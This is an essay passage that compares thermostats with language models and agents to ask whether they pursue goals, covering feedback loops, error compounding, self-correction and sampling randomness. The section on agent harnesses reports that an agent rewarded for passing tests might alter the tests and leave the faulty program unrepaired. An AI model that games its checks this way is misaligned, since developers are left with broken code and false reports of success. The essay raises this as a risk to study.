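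According to Rosenblueth and colleagues, a system can pursue a goal without correcting itself along the way. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to guide the strike once it has begun. They still called the strike purposeful, because the snake gets a signal from its target before it moves. A model that reads a question and writes an answer without revising it could be goal-directed in the same way. A lack of correction would show that the model works differently from a thermostat but, on this account, not that it lacks a goal.

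Engineers call this kind of control open-loop. For the example room, an open-loop controller would be a timer that runs the cooler for 3.3 minutes and then rests it for 5. The timer holds the temperature steady as long as the room cools and warms at its usual rates. If the sun comes out and the room warms by 0.21°C a minute instead of 0.2°C, each cycle ends 0.05°C warmer than it began, which adds up to about a third of a degree an hour. A thermostat would run the cooler a little longer. A closed loop can also fail. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that follows a moving light but turns too far each time, so its swings grow until it misses the light altogether.

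### Tomasello's case for feedback control

The psychologist Michael Tomasello holds that feedback control is what makes a being an agent. His book *The Evolution of Agency*, quoted in emptywheel's *free will agency and evolution* (2023), distinguishes agents from other beings by their "feedback control organization". An agent in this sense directs its behaviour toward goals, makes informed decisions and monitors its own behaviour. In *Agency and Intentionality*, Tomasello (2025) argues that organisms cannot be prepared in advance for every situation, so some have evolved to choose a course of action on the spot and check whether it is working. An organism with only fixed routines, like the timer on a sunny day, would follow them even when they didn't suit the conditions.

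In his September 2025 paper on artificial agents, Tomasello suggests that studying how agency evolved could help researchers make AI models more human-like. The paper's abstract mentions neither thermostats nor language models, so applying his criterion of feedback control and informed decision-making to them requires interpretation. Neither machine clearly meets both parts. A thermostat has feedback control but hardly makes informed decisions, and it does not check whether its commands are working, so if the cooler breaks down, it leaves the switch closed indefinitely. A language model can take far more information into account, but it is unclear whether it has feedback control.

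Tomasello's evolutionary argument explains well why feedback helps organisms reach their goals in an unpredictable world. The snake example makes it less convincing as an argument that nothing can have a goal without feedback, although Tomasello could reply that a snake that misses will strike again. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* points out that feedback explains how a system approaches an active target, but not how that target became active. The occupant sets a thermostat's target by turning the dial, and the prompt largely determines a chatbot's.

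### The argument that errors compound

The best-known argument that text generation cannot correct itself comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, pictured all possible sequences of tokens as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Each new token has some probability *e* of leaving the smaller tree. If there is no way back, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is:

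P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 1,000-token answer has a 0.004% chance. Making the model more accurate slows this decline but doesn't stop it. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens at an error rate of 1%, and about every 700 tokens at 0.1%.

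LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)", and PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* reports that he was still calling such models "doomed" in September 2025. His proposed redesign has an explicit objective that measures how far a predicted outcome is from the goal, and it searches for actions that reduce this distance. The distance works like a thermostat's error signal. In those terms, his complaint is that ordinary text generation has no error signal.

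The formula makes two important assumptions, that errors are independent of one another and that the model can never repair them. Miranda lists a third, that the error rate is the same at every position. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun called independence a strong assumption in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether the process might correct itself.

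Giving up independence does not necessarily help the model, because one error can make the next more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with a simple approximation for the chance of an error at step *t* of a chain of reasoning:

qₜ ≈ q̄ (1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

Here q̄ is the chance of an error when all earlier steps are correct, and *c* is how strongly earlier errors disturb later steps. If q̄ is 1% and *c* is 0.05, the chance of an error rises to about 11% by the fiftieth step. As in an amplifier, feeding the output back makes the deviation grow. These values are illustrative, and the paper presents the formula as a qualitative approximation, not fitted to data.

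Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that LeCun's formula goes wrong by treating all tokens alike. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended noticeably on distant context. These "key" tokens include factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic, while grammar and the surrounding words largely determine the rest. The chance of a correct answer then has two factors, one for the *k* key tokens and one for the others:

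P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If 9 tokens in a 100-token answer are key, and the model has a 1% chance of error on each of those and makes no errors elsewhere, the chance of a correct answer is 91%, instead of 37% under LeCun's formula. But most of that improvement comes from assuming fewer errors overall. If the model still makes one error per hundred tokens on average and all of them fall on key tokens, each key token is wrong about 11% of the time. The chance of a correct answer is then 35%, slightly worse than under LeCun's formula. That chance would decline more slowly with length if the number of key tokens grew more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis, and acknowledge that they have not fitted their curves to data.

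They also cite a method that improves accuracy without any repair. A program has the model answer the same question several times and takes the most common answer. This raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The result shows that the model's mistakes often differ between attempts, which is evidence against the idea that long answers are bound to fail. But no attempt receives information about the mistakes in another, so the result is not evidence of feedback.

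The assumption that errors are beyond repair matters more. Miranda suggests replacing it with a model that has two states, on track and off track, and some chance of returning at each step. If *r* is the chance of returning, the probability of being on track after *n* tokens is:

P(on track) = r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) · (1 − e − r)ⁿ

When *r* is zero, this reduces to LeCun's formula. The table shows the effect of repair at an error rate of 1% per token.

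| Chance of repair per token | On track after 100 tokens | On track after 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% |

Even a small chance of repair stops the decline towards zero. The two formulas measure slightly different things, since LeCun's requires every token to be right, while the two-state model allows mistakes that the text later corrects. The more lenient standard is fairer for a comparison with a thermostat, because people judge a thermostat by whether the temperature comes back to 24°C. A thermostat would fail within minutes if the room had to stay at exactly that temperature.

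Miranda proposes testing which formula better describes language models that work with a verifier, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs, but reports no results. Experiments would have to determine whether models correct mistakes without a verifier.

### Models that correct their own reasoning

The most direct test is to plant a mistake and see what the model does next, much as one might open a door to see whether a thermostat brings the temperature back down. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports a test in which researchers inserted errors into the reasoning of models with 7 billion to 671 billion weights and checked whether each model recovered within the same answer.

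Every model corrected some of the errors, including models whose developers had not advertised training them to do so. But the errors still meaningfully lowered the accuracy of every model except R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. Factors other than reasoning training also helped, since two general-purpose models with about 70 billion weights recovered roughly as well on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, as QwQ 32B Preview, a smaller reasoning model. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

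One of the corrections reads, "However, the problem states that the discount is 30%, not 50%." The 30% in the problem serves as the set point, and the 50% in the model's reasoning serves as the reading. The difference between them leads the model to write new text that removes the error. This fits the restricted definition of feedback from 1943, although the model compares only text. It also contradicts the assumption that a model can never recover from an error.

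Such corrections are much less dependable than a thermostat's. Earlier studies found that models reliably fix an error when the text attributes it to someone else, but fail to fix the identical error in their own output. In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) offer a mathematical theory of this "blind spot". They report that the theory's predictions matched the measured rates to within 3.2% (root-mean-square error) in experiments on four language models and a probe of an image generator.

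The blind spot is only partial, because all the models in the experiment with planted errors corrected some of them. But it shows that having an error in the input is not enough for a model to correct it, since whether the model acts on the same mismatch depends on whose mistake it appears to be. A thermostat responds the same way to a reading of 24.5°C whether the sun or an open door warmed the room.

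Training data may be part of the explanation. Published books and articles seldom show a wrong step followed by its correction, because authors usually remove their mistakes first. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) therefore examines whether training on "retry" data, in which a mistaken step is immediately corrected, produces better reasoning than training on the same amount of error-free text. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) applies a similar idea to the numbers inside the network. During training, the researchers occasionally corrupt some of these numbers at random, so the model can do well only if it learns to detect and correct wrong values before going on.

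In both approaches, developers deliberately build in error correction, as a manufacturer does with a thermostat. The manufacturer wires the connection between error and response directly, while the developers shape it through training, but the feedback exists either way.

Software can also do some of the correcting. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) starts from LeCun's point that a model cannot take back a token it has already produced. It proposes checkpoints at which the system erases and regenerates passages where the model was uncertain. The system can then remove a mistake instead of writing a correction after it. But uncertainty is an imperfect sign of error, because a model can be confidently wrong. A thermostat has the same weakness if its sensor reads one degree too low, because it will hold the room at about 25°C when set to 24°C.

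A bare model can correct errors as a thermostat does only if the outcome is a feature of the text, such as a solution that agrees with the problem. The model's input includes the text it has already generated, and so includes any mismatch between the solution and the problem. When training leads the model to correct the mismatch, generation is a closed loop with negative feedback. At other times, the loop carries the mistake forward. If the outcome is outside the text, the bare model works in an open loop. It could write "The room has now cooled to 24°C" at any temperature, and its next token would depend on that sentence and not on the room.

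Language models repair some of their mistakes, so LeCun's formula does not show that long answers are bound to fail. He was right, however, that autoregression alone does not guarantee correction.

### When a person reports the result

A chatbot receives the user's next message, which the bare model does not produce for itself. As Wong describes, the user's prompts and the chatbot's replies form a continuous context that can shape later responses. If the user turns on the cooler as advised and writes ten minutes later that the room is still at 25°C, the user has closed the feedback loop, and the chatbot can suggest checking whether a window is open.

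The loop is more direct when the outcome concerns the user. Suppose a chatbot is teaching someone to add fractions, and the learner answers that 1/2 + 1/3 is 2/5. That answer is an effect of the lesson so far and also a measure of how much the learner still has to learn. The chatbot might explain common denominators again, then set another problem to see whether the explanation worked. The difference between the learner's answer and the right one controls what the chatbot does next, which is negative feedback in the restricted sense.

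A model may also correct a mistake more easily after a message from the user. If the blind spot depends on whose error it appears to be, a user who points out a wrong figure, or pastes it into a new question, makes it appear to come from outside the model. This could explain why a chatbot sometimes immediately corrects a mistake it had just repeated several times, although Petrova and Vejsiu's findings do not establish this.

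The feedback loop stays closed only as long as the user reports how the chatbot's advice worked out. It opens if the user takes the advice and never comes back, or reports only what fits the advice. A thermostat would be in a similar position if it had no sensor and depended on the occupant to call out the temperature. It could still control the room, but the controller would then include the occupant. Likewise, a chatbot whose goal lies outside the conversation can be part of a system with negative feedback, but a person does the sensing and often decides what counts as success.

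### When results return through a harness

An agent can receive the results of its actions without waiting for a person. Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a program so that it passes 40 tests. The harness gives the model the request and a list of the tools it can use. The model writes a command to run the tests, and the harness executes it and adds the output, which shows three failures, to the model's input. The model then changes a line of the program and runs the tests again. This continues until all the tests pass or the harness reaches its limit on attempts.

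This loop has the same elements as a thermostat's, but they are spread over several places. The agent senses the program's behaviour by running the tests. The test software compares that behaviour with the expected results, and the model compares the test report with the developer's request. The test files, the request and the harness's stopping rule together define success. In a thermostat with a bimetallic strip, the strip does both the sensing and the comparison.

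*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* argues that this division separates current agents from animals. The title refers to Descartes's separation of mind and body, but the paper uses it only to describe a design and makes no claim about minds. In a brain, the parts that predict, choose actions and register errors constantly influence one another. In an agent, the harness typically determines which tools exist, what counts as success, when to stop, how to recover from a failure and what to remember. The model can take these settings into account only if the harness includes them in the model's input.

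The paper describes several drawbacks of this arrangement. Small changes to the wording or format of the input can change what the agent does, even if the task stays the same. Anything the designers did not think to put into words, such as how certain a reading is, never reaches the model. A model that learned mainly from records of what people did may also predict poorly what its own actions can achieve. LeCun's worry applies to actions as well as to tokens. The paper notes that systems trained to imitate recorded behaviour are prone to compounding errors, since a mistake can lead to situations the recordings do not cover.

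The division also has advantages. Much of the text a model learns from contains the results of control, because people wrote it after solving problems and fixing their mistakes. The model can therefore start with workable ways of breaking down a task, which an animal or robot would have to discover by trial and error. Developers can also record what passes between the model and the harness and restrict what the model can do.

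Even if the model only predicts text and the goal belongs to the harness, the whole system may still have a goal. A thermostat is divided as well, since a person chooses the set point and a separate machine cools the room. Rosenblueth and colleagues defined purpose by what an object does, so they would have no reason to deny that a system has a purpose just because different parts do the comparing and the acting. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* itself describes agents as turning prediction into closed-loop control.

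The best reply to a strict separation of prediction from control, made in the same paper, is that the division is weakening. Developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning on whole sequences of actions, rewarding the ones that lead to success. The model can then learn which tool to use, when to stop and how to recover, which were once set by rules in the harness. The model in the example might learn to rerun all 40 tests after every change, to catch any repair that breaks something elsewhere. Because the text interface can stay the same, control can move into the model without any visible change in how the agent works.

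This kind of training also creates a new way to fail. The paper warns that an agent may learn to exploit gaps in the reward or in the harness's checks. An agent rewarded for passing tests might, for example, change the tests and leave the faulty program alone. Its feedback would be working perfectly, in the sense that the number of failed tests would fall to zero. Similarly, if someone holds an ice cube against a thermostat's sensor, the reading falls while the room stays warm. An agent with access to the test files can tamper with its own feedback in this way, which a thermostat has no means of doing.

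The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* raises the broader objection that engineers cannot simply join modules for perception, planning and action and expect robust goal-directed behaviour. Animals keep pursuing goals over long periods while balancing competing aims, and building a machine that does the same has proved difficult. This is a good reason to doubt that an assembled agent will be reliable, but not to deny that it has negative feedback, because even a controller that works badly, like the machine that overshoots the moving light, has feedback.

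An agent therefore corrects errors as a thermostat does, provided that the results of its actions reach it and the remaining gap affects what it does next. A harness does not guarantee the second condition, since an agent could receive a test report and still follow a fixed plan. An experimenter could check this by having the harness return the same report after every action, whatever happened, and comparing the agent's commands with those it gives when the reports are true. If the commands were the same even when the true reports differed from the fixed one, the agent was in effect working in an open loop, without guidance from the results. A thermostat passes the equivalent test, because if its sensor sticks at 25°C, the cooler keeps running however cold the room becomes.

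## Whether determinism or randomness matters to having a goal

A thermostat with a stuck sensor gives the same command every time. An agent built on a language model might start the cooler in one run and leave it off in the next, even from the same starting text, because a program picks the tokens at random. This difference doesn't settle which machine has a goal, since both the thermostat's fixed response and the agent's randomness can be taken as evidence against having one.

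### Two arguments that point in opposite directions

The argument against the thermostat has two premises:

1. A system aims at an outcome only if it could have done something else in the same situation.
2. With a given reading and switch position, a thermostat can do only one thing.

It follows that a thermostat does not aim at anything. A language model at least meets the condition in the first premise, since the same text can lead it to output either "on" or "off".

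The argument against the language model has three premises:

1. A system aims at an outcome only if something about that outcome guides what it does.
2. Nothing guides a random output.
3. When a program samples a model's tokens, the output is random.

It follows that the model does not aim at anything, whereas the thermostat might, because its error signal guides the switch.

If every event is either fixed by earlier events or random, then accepting both the argument from determinism and the argument from randomness means that nothing could have a goal, including a person reaching for a glass of water. It is more likely that both arguments contain a mistake.

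The first argument wrongly requires that the system could have done something else in the same situation. This requirement comes from the debate about free will, where many philosophers think that people deserve blame only for what they could have avoided. Pursuing a goal requires less. A thermostat has to do different things in different situations, and it does, since it starts the cooler at 24.5°C and stops it at 23.5°C. A thermostat that did different things in the *same* situation would usually control the room's temperature less well. Philosophers dispute whether it is enough for free will that a system would have acted differently in a different situation, but none of the accounts of goals described earlier requires more than that.

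The second argument depends on what "random" means.

### Two meanings of "random"

In their 1943 paper, Rosenblueth and colleagues saw no conflict between purpose and determinism, but they labelled purposeless behaviour "random", which seems at first to suggest that randomness rules out having a goal.

Rosenblueth and colleagues traced the supposed conflict between purpose and determinism to the old idea of "final causes". On that idea, the goal brings about the action, so a cool room at ten past three would cause the cooler to start at three. Scientists had no use for causes that come after their effects, and they dropped the concept of purpose along with them. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought dropping purpose was a mistake. A thermostat's error signal exists before the cooler starts, so the cause doesn't have to come from the future. They therefore called purposefulness "quite independent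 of causality" and contrasted teleology with "non-teleology" instead of with determinism. Their clock and torpedo can be equally determined, although only the torpedo has a purpose.

In the 1943 paper, "random" describes behaviour that an observer does not interpret as directed to a goal, whereas in statistics it describes an outcome for which the known facts give only probabilities. The paper's roulette wheel is random in both senses. The ball follows ordinary mechanics, so someone who measured its speed and the wheel's precisely enough could in principle predict where it will land. Gamblers cannot, so the result is statistically random to them. The wheel is purposeless because nothing connects the winning number to a goal, and that would still be true if gamblers could predict every result.

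Now suppose a crooked casino hides a magnet under the roulette wheel to pull the ball slightly towards numbers nobody has bet on. No one can predict a single spin, but the casino wins more over the evening. The results are still statistically random, yet an observer who compared them with the bets could see what they were directed at. The 1943 paper gives no example of such a machine, although its definition of purpose seems to cover one.

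### A thermostat that samples

A thermostat could work like the crooked wheel. Suppose that once a minute it reads the temperature, calculates a probability from the error, and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the probability, the cooler runs for the next minute. Otherwise it stays off. The probability is:

P(cooling on) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/τ))

Here d is how many degrees the room is above the set point, and τ controls how random the choice is. This is the softmax formula for two options with scores d and 0, and τ has the same role as a language model's sampling temperature. At 25°C, where d is 1, the probability of cooling is 0.98 if τ is 0.25, 0.73 if τ is 1, and 0.52 if τ is 10.

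At the example room's usual rates of warming and cooling, the average change in degrees per minute is:

0.2 × (1 − P) − 0.3 × P = 0.2 − 0.5P

This is zero when P is 0.4, which is also the share of the time that the ordinary thermostat runs the cooler. Solving the first formula for P = 0.4 gives d = −τ × ln 1.5, or about −0.41τ. The room settles slightly below the set point because at 24°C the thermostat would run the cooler half the time, which is more than is needed to hold the temperature steady.

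If the room moves away from this resting temperature, the probability P changes and the room tends to drift back. Near the resting temperature, each degree of deviation changes P by P(1 − P)/τ, or 0.24/τ. Multiplying by 0.5 gives a pull back of 0.12/τ degrees a minute for each degree of deviation.

| τ | Chance of cooling at 25°C | Resting temperature | Pull back per degree of deviation | Typical distance from resting temperature |
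|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 23.9°C | 0.48°C a minute | 0.3°C |
| 1 | 0.73 | 23.6°C | 0.12°C a minute | 0.5°C |
| 10 | 0.52 | 19.9°C | 0.012°C a minute | 1.6°C |

The last column is an approximate standard deviation, which depends on how strongly the pull counteracts the random draws. A manufacturer could correct the resting temperature by shifting the formula so that P is 0.4 at 24°C, but the pull would be just as weak.

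As τ approaches zero, the device becomes an ordinary switch without a band, turning the cooler on above 24°C and off below it. With one decision a minute, the room then stays between 23.7 and 24.2°C. As τ increases, control weakens gradually, without suddenly stopping at any value.

Control disappears only when the choice ignores the error. If τ grows without limit, the thermostat in effect tosses a fair coin, and the room cools by an average of 0.05°C a minute, or 3°C an hour, however cold it already is. If the probability is instead fixed at 0.4, the temperature has no average drift, but nothing brings it back when it wanders. It will typically be about 2°C from where it started after an hour, and about 4°C after four hours.

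Over a long period, the device with the fixed probability runs the cooler as often as the sampling thermostat does, so someone who saw only the total number of "on" and "off" commands could not tell them apart. That person would have to compare the commands with the temperature, or warm the room to 26°C and wait. With τ at 1, the sampling thermostat then runs the cooler 88% of the time, and the room starts to cool by about 0.24°C a minute. With the fixed probability, the temperature stays around 26°C at first and then wanders.

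MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness also falls gradually as τ rises. In the earlier one-decision test, which starts the room at 24.5 or 23.5°C, the sampling thermostat scores 0.33 when τ is 0.25, 0.03 when τ is 1, and almost 0 when τ is 10. The score at τ = 1 is low because a single command is right only 62% of the time. But this small advantage over chance adds up over many commands, enough to keep the room within about half a degree of its resting temperature most of the time.

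The premise that nothing guides a random output is therefore false, because the error affects the probability of each command even though a random number settles which one is issued. For a language model, the question is likewise whether its probabilities change in ways that favour an outcome, and the fact that the program samples from them does not answer that.

### Taking the randomness out of a language model

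The randomness is also easy to remove. The simplest way is to set the sampling temperature to zero, which is called greedy decoding and needs no random numbers. If two tokens tie for the highest score, the program typically picks the one listed first in the vocabulary, so it breaks the tie the same way each time.

Sampling can be repeatable too. Most programs get their random numbers from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces a random-looking sequence from a starting value called a seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, make the point by writing the same step in two ways:

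Y ~ D(P(· | S))

Y = D(P(· | S), R)

S is the information the model receives, P(· | S) is the model's probabilities given S, D is the method for choosing tokens, and Y is the output. The first line describes the output as a draw from a distribution. The second adds R, the state of the random number generator. Once R is fixed, the inputs determine the output, just as the temperature determines the position of the thermostat's switch.

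If two copies of a model start with the same text and the same seed, they will produce the same output, provided that the computers do the arithmetic identically. The same text gives the same probabilities for the next token, and the same seed gives the same random number, so both copies pick the same token. After the program adds that token, the two texts still match and both random number generators have advanced by one step, so every later token will match too. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script for trying this with two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small early language model.

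LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a method that makes sampling look even more like greedy decoding. The software uses the seed to calculate a noise value for each token, adds it to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen as often as it would be in ordinary sampling. The same input and seed always give the same token, even at a sampling temperature above zero.

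An operator can make a model's output random or repeatable without changing its weights. If having a goal depended on whether the output is random, the operator could give the model a goal or take one away by setting the sampling temperature to zero. Fixing the seed would have the same effect, even though no single answer need look different. It is hard to believe that having a goal depends on these settings.

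The model would choose each token with the same probability if its pseudo-random generator, which only imitates chance, were replaced with a physical source such as electrical noise. The operator could not replay such a run from a seed, but if someone had recorded the noise, feeding in the recording would reproduce the answer word for word.

### Why answers still vary at a sampling temperature of zero

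A model running on a server often gives different answers to the same question, even with greedy decoding. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the cause as "not stochastic, but numerical".

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real computers keep many more digits, but a language model does an enormous number of additions.

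When two tokens have almost the same score, a small difference can change which one is picked. In an example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), greedy decoding picks "eggs" in one run and "butter" in another because rounding changes which one scores higher. The rest of the text can then be quite different.

A common explanation for why the order of addition changes between runs was that a graphics processor does many calculations at once, and they finish in an unpredictable order. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues published a different explanation in *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. Willison (2025), a software developer, found their case against the older explanation convincing, since a language model's calculations usually do not involve addition whose order depends on which processor finishes first.

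Horace He and colleagues attributed the variation to other users' requests. To save time, a server processes several people's requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the low-level routines that do the arithmetic divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The same question can therefore go through a different order of addition at different times. Repeating the request with exactly the same batch could give the same result, but users can't see or control what else is in the batch.

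Nowrin's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a set of university slides about the post, gives the results of the post's main experiment. The researchers asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a sampling temperature of zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. When the researchers replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

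Later tests found the same effect elsewhere. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports running one prompt alone and in four different batches. In one of the batches, the answer changed from the 58th token on. This shows that changing the batch can alter the text, but not how often it does. In sets of 50 trials, LMSYS got up to 18 different outputs from the same prompt in normal mode, but only one in its deterministic mode.

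Making a model's outputs repeatable slows it down. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 61.5% in the Thinking Machines experiment, and recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reduced the extra time per token to between 4% and 17% on two larger models. With fixed seeds, each of its 512 test runs at a sampling temperature of 1 gave the same output when repeated in different batches.

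Xin and colleagues also measured how much the variation affects the result. They gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, using greedy decoding and the standard software.

| Model | Problems where the text changed | Problems where the final answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 (60%) | 33 (2.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 (37%) | 16 (1.2%) |

The models usually reached the same answer in different words, so the tokens can vary without changing the outcome. This is at least a weak form of the persistence that some accounts require of a goal. It does not prove that the models have goals, because a system that simply maps problems to answers could be equally stable.

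An ordinary thermostat has a similar weakness near its threshold. When the room is almost exactly at 24.5°C, a tiny disturbance in the sensor can make the switch close a few seconds earlier or later. This makes the timing unpredictable, but the room still returns to the same temperature band.

### Random steps towards a steady end

Some organisms and machines rely on randomness to reach a particular result. The bacterium *Escherichia coli*, for example, finds food by run-and-tumble movement. It swims fairly straight for about a second, tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second, and sets off again in a largely random direction. It cannot turn directly towards food, but it tumbles less often when it senses that the concentration of food has risen over the last few seconds. Runs that happen to lead towards food therefore last longer.

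As a simplified example, suppose that a bacterium in a narrow tube swims at 20 micrometres a second and is equally likely to go left or right after each tumble. If runs towards the food last 1.5 seconds on average and runs away from it last 1 second, the bacterium swims 30 micrometres towards the food for every 20 away from it. It gains 10 micrometres in 2.5 seconds of swimming, or 4 micrometres a second, even though it picks each direction at random. If it tumbled equally often in both directions, it would wander like the room with the fixed probability of cooling.

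Rosenblueth and colleagues counted simple reactions of single-celled organisms as purposeful behaviour with feedback. Their example was an amoeba, which follows a source without predicting where the source will go. They did not discuss bacteria, but the run-and-tumble movement of bacteria also fits their description, because it is directed at food overall even though the direction of each run is statistically random.

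The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine that used random numbers in another way, which he called the homeostat in *Design for a Brain* (1952). It had four connected units, each with a magnet that could swing to either side. The further a magnet swung, the more current its unit sent to the others, and this current pushed their magnets. The direction and strength of the connections determined whether the magnets settled in the centre or swung further and further out.

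Ashby took the values for the connections from a published table of random numbers and put them on four rotary switches. Each switch had 25 positions, which gave 390,625 combinations. A switch did not move as long as its magnet stayed near the centre. If the magnet swung out to about 45 degrees, the switch stepped through its positions until one brought the magnet back.

In one demonstration, Ashby's operator reversed a connection so that a unit pushed its own magnet the wrong way. The magnet swung out, and the switch moved on one position to a new value, which happened to work. After a second reversal, the first three values failed and the fourth brought the magnet back to the centre.

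Ashby compared the homeostat with an autopilot that keeps an aeroplane level. If a mechanic connects the autopilot to the wing controls the wrong way round, it responds to a slight roll by making it worse, and keeps doing so. A homeostat would also worsen the roll at first, but once the roll became large, it would change its connections until the plane levelled. A thermostat with its switch wired backwards has the same fault as the autopilot. If it could change its connections as the homeostat does, it could get the room back under control without a repair. It would also come closer than an ordinary thermostat to Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, because it would change its rule when its commands had different effects.

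The random table supplied the homeostat with new connection values, but the 45-degree limit made it discard the ones that failed. A machine that kept changing its connections at random, even after finding ones that worked, would not keep its magnets in the centre for long.

Ashby also used the homeostat to explain how a system can be both determined and apparently spontaneous. Someone who watches only the magnets sees the machine suddenly change its behavior for no visible reason. Someone who can also see the positions of the switches and the values on them can predict the change. Both descriptions are correct, but they cover different parts of the system. Sampling from a language model likewise looks spontaneous to someone who sees only the text, but determined to someone who also knows the state of the random number generator.

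An agent built on a language model can vary its steps too. Hydari and Iqbal give an example, with made-up numbers, of an agent handling a customer's refund request. The agent has a 64% chance of looking up the order first, a 20% chance of passing the case to someone else, a 14% chance of asking a question, and a 2% chance of refusing. Several of these first steps could lead to the same refund. But Hydari and Iqbal also stress that one different token can lead the agent to a different result for the customer. An agent can therefore vary its steps at random and still reach the same end, but it is not guaranteed to.

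### The luck objection

What chance contributes is an old question in the debate about free will. Some philosophers think that people are free only if earlier events do not determine all their choices. The luck objection is that undetermined choices would be a matter of luck, and luck gives people no extra control over what they do. Suppose that a woman is deciding whether to keep a promise, and that someone could rewind the world to the moment before her decision 1,000 times. If her choice is undetermined, she might keep the promise in 700 of the replays and break it in the other 300. Her character, reasons and earlier thoughts are the same each time, so nothing about her explains why she kept it in one replay and broke it in another, and the difference seems to be luck.

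The sampling thermostat shows the effects of the random draw and the error separately. With τ at 1 and the room at 25°C, the cooler would start in about 731 of 1,000 replays, and only the random draw explains why it starts in some replays and not in others. At 23°C it would start in about 269, and the error explains that difference. The thermostat controls the room by starting the cooler more often when the room is warmer, and the difference between the two temperatures would be larger if the device were less random.

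Defenders of undetermined choice reply that chance does not rule out control. If someone with an unsteady hand throws a dart at the bullseye and hits it, she has hit what she aimed at, even though she could easily have missed. This is a good answer to the claim that a random output cannot have an aim, but it does not show that the unsteadiness helped her aim.

Randomness would not give a goal to a device that had none, either. A timer that ran the cooler for a random number of minutes could do something else in exactly the same situation, which meets the requirement in the first argument. But it still would not respond to the temperature, so it would be no closer to aiming at 24°C than a timer with a fixed schedule.

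## Whether a model that outputs probabilities has one stable goal

Even without random token selection, a language model's network divides its probability among many continuations, which may serve different aims. Suppose the input is "It is 23°C in here, so please turn on the", and the network gives "heater" a probability of 50% and "cooler" 45%. Greedy decoding would pick "heater" every time, but the probability would still be divided, and a small change in the input's wording might put "cooler" ahead.

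A spread of probabilities often reflects different wordings rather than conflicting goals, as it did with "on" and "running" in the earlier three-word example. Measuring how divided a model is between goals would require adding up the probabilities of all the continuations that serve each goal. If texts that cool the room had 99% of the probability, the model would hardly be divided, however many wordings shared that 99%. The harder case is a model that gives substantial probability to conflicting goals, because it is then unclear whether the goal belongs to the network, a single conversation, the character that a chatbot presents, or nothing at all.

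### Role play and twenty questions

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) makes the best-known case against a stable goal. It describes a base model as a simulator that can play a vast number of characters. If the prompt introduces a helpful assistant, the most plausible continuation is what such an assistant would write. The user's messages then add to or override that description, which changes the character. The training text includes many stories about rejected lovers and about AI systems that attack people to protect themselves, so a conversation can lead the model into those roles. On this view, a threatening reply comes from a role and does not reveal the model's real agenda.

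Shanahan and colleagues think a language model is more like an improvising actor than one who has studied a part, because the model does not settle on one character in advance. Its probabilities cover all the characters that fit the text so far, which they call a "superposition", and each new passage makes some of those characters less likely.

They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose a chatbot takes the first role, and its answers so far imply that the object is found in a kitchen and runs on electricity. The user gives up, and the chatbot reveals that the object was a kettle. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a toaster, which fits the earlier answers equally well. A person who had been thinking of a kettle would name it both times. The chatbot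 never chose an object, and only produced answers consistent with the previous ones.

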